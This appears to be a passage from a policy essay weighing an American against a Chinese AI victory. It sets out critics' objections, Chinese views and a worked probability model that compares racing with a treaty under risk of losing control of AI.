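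Amodei takes seriously the risk that democracies will turn AI against their own citizens, which he compares to an immune system attacking the body it protects. He says the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, then use AI to work out citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He wants new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

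Others doubt that the protection would hold. *Alignment to Evil*, another forum post, cites Anthropic's dispute with the US military over the mass surveillance of Americans, in which Anthropic's main competitors seemed to give in. The writer also worries that a treaty to halt AI development could save humanity from extinction but still lead to the tyranny its opponents fear, because governments would decide how the halt ended and authoritarians might capture whatever project built superintelligence afterward.

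Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar complaint about the companies. He agrees with Amodei that competition is making AI more dangerous, but he thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. He also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. If the winner were a company that the US government could not restrain, it would be misleading to describe the result as "the US wins".

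Another argument is that Party control threatens foreigners less than Amodei believes. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* distinguishes an autocratic government, which mistreats its own people, from an aggressive one, which threatens others. China's last major war was in 1979, and the United States has fought several since. That record is relevant but a weak guide to how either country would behave once nobody could resist it. China has threatened Taiwan for decades, even while it had a great deal to lose from a war.

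*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong post, questions the common assumption in its title. One commenter expects the Party to share the wealth from AI more fairly than the United States would. China's current economy offers little support for this, since official Chinese figures show incomes there are about as unequal as in the United States, or more so.

These objections are good reasons to score an American victory below 1, but they don't show that it would be as bad as a Chinese one. A would-be dictator in the United States would still have to overcome elections, independent courts, state governments and several competing laboratories, obstacles that China's leader doesn't face.

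### Chinese accounts of what is at stake

Liu, the DeepSeek engineer, thinks society may end up with either "communism" or "Cyberpunk 2077", after a video game in which corporations dominate a violent city. In the first future, production increases enormously and everyone lives much better. He stopped describing that future after one sentence because he worried that the censors would block his post. In the second, a few companies keep the best AI for themselves.

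In Zhang's translation, Liu said that Anthropic controlling the best AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent, but reports that Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu and that prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered his post sympathetically. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and says this is why he stays at DeepSeek.

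Like Amodei, Liu fears that whoever controls AI will have permanent power over everyone else, but they disagree about who is likely to abuse that power. Liu proposes publishing the models, which would not help prevent humans from losing control of AI and could make that more likely. His remark about the censors also shows that the Party already limits what its citizens can say about the future, even when they are praising communism.

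Chinese officials put more weight on sovereignty. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It would object on the same grounds to Amodei's hope of getting information past the censors. At home, its rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A Party official might therefore rate an American victory as low as Amodei rates a Chinese one, and for much the same reason, that a foreign power would use its technological strength to impose its values.

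It is harder to know what ordinary Chinese people think. More than 90% say they support the Party when surveys ask directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) used a method that hides each person's answer from the interviewer and found support between 50% and 70%. This suggests that many people are afraid to answer honestly, but also that a majority may really support the Party. Americans who assign Party rule a very low value are partly guessing at the views of the 1.4 billion people who would live under it longest.

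### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows when c changes which plan looks best. Suppose racing has a 30% chance of ending in loss of control. If people keep control, the United States wins 90% of the time and China wins 10%. Suppose a treaty cuts the chance of losing control to 10%. If people keep control under the treaty, there is a 30% chance that China cheats and wins, and a 70% chance of the good outcome.

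Racing is worth 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1c), or 0.63 + 0.07c, and the treaty is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3c), or 0.63 + 0.27c. The number in front of c is the overall chance of Party control, which is 7% with racing and 27% with the treaty.

| Plan | c = 0.5 | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, 30% chance of losing control | 0.665 | 0.63 | 0.595 |
| Treaty, 30% chance that China cheats and wins | 0.765 | 0.63 | 0.495 |
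| Racing, 15% chance of losing control | 0.8075 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Treaty, 10% chance that China cheats and wins | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.765 |

With the original probabilities, the two plans tie if Party control and loss of control are equally bad. The treaty is better if Party control is the less bad of the two, and racing is better if Party control is worse. The tie falls at this point because the probabilities chosen happen to give both plans a 63% chance of the good outcome.

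Changing the probabilities can matter more than changing c. If racing has a 15% chance of losing control, it beats the original treaty at c = 0.5, by 0.8075 to 0.765, and the treaty leads only if c is above about 0.73. But if the chance that China cheats and wins falls to 10%, the treaty beats both versions of racing in every column. Even someone who rates Party rule as worse than extinction, at c = −0.5, would prefer the treaty to the riskier race if the chance that China cheats and wins were below about 23%.

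The comparison also depends on how good the good outcomes are. Suppose the United States might abuse its victory, so winning the race is worth 0.8 instead of 1. At the original odds, the value of racing then falls to 0.504 + 0.07c, and the treaty is better unless c is below −0.63. But a successful treaty would leave the Party ruling China with whatever AI both sides allowed. If that makes a successful treaty worth 0.9, and an American victory is still worth 1, racing is better unless c is above about 0.32.

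### Values or odds?

MIRI and Aschenbrenner disagree mostly about how likely each outcome is. If racing had a 95% chance of ending in loss of control, it would have only a 0.5% chance of leaving China in charge, so c would barely affect racing's score. A Chinese government that cheated on the treaty would probably lose control of its AI too. Someone who accepted these odds could fear the Party as much as Aschenbrenner does and still want a halt.

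Most AI researchers put the danger much lower. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports a survey of thousands of them in which the median estimate of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5–10%, depending on the wording, and the average was 15–20%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. These figures show that experts differ by enough to change the answer, although none is specific to an all-out race, as the example requires.

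The probability that China would cheat and win is also uncertain, given its mixed record with past agreements. For the outcome assigned 30% in the example, China would have to cheat, avoid discovery, keep control of what it built and reach superintelligence before the United States could respond. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If so, American companies could probably recover quickly from a broken agreement, and 30% looks high. It would look more reasonable if a secret project needed little hardware.

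The disagreements about values are between people like Amodei, who is terrified of AI-backed authoritarianism, and people who would accept Party rule as tolerable or even fairly good. Liu and Amodei disagree about the value of an American victory, and better data on chips or inspections would not settle that. But part of c is factual, because people who share values can still disagree about whether AI would make a dictatorship permanent.

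The numbers in the example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The model also leaves out war, and including it could make racing look worse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls a world war fought with AI the worst possible outcome. The odds also depend on one another, since a China that cheated on a treaty would probably hurry, making loss of control more likely. Someone who argues that the United States must race because a Chinese victory would be terrible has given only a value for c. Deciding whether to race also requires an estimate of how likely racing is to end in a disaster that no country wins.
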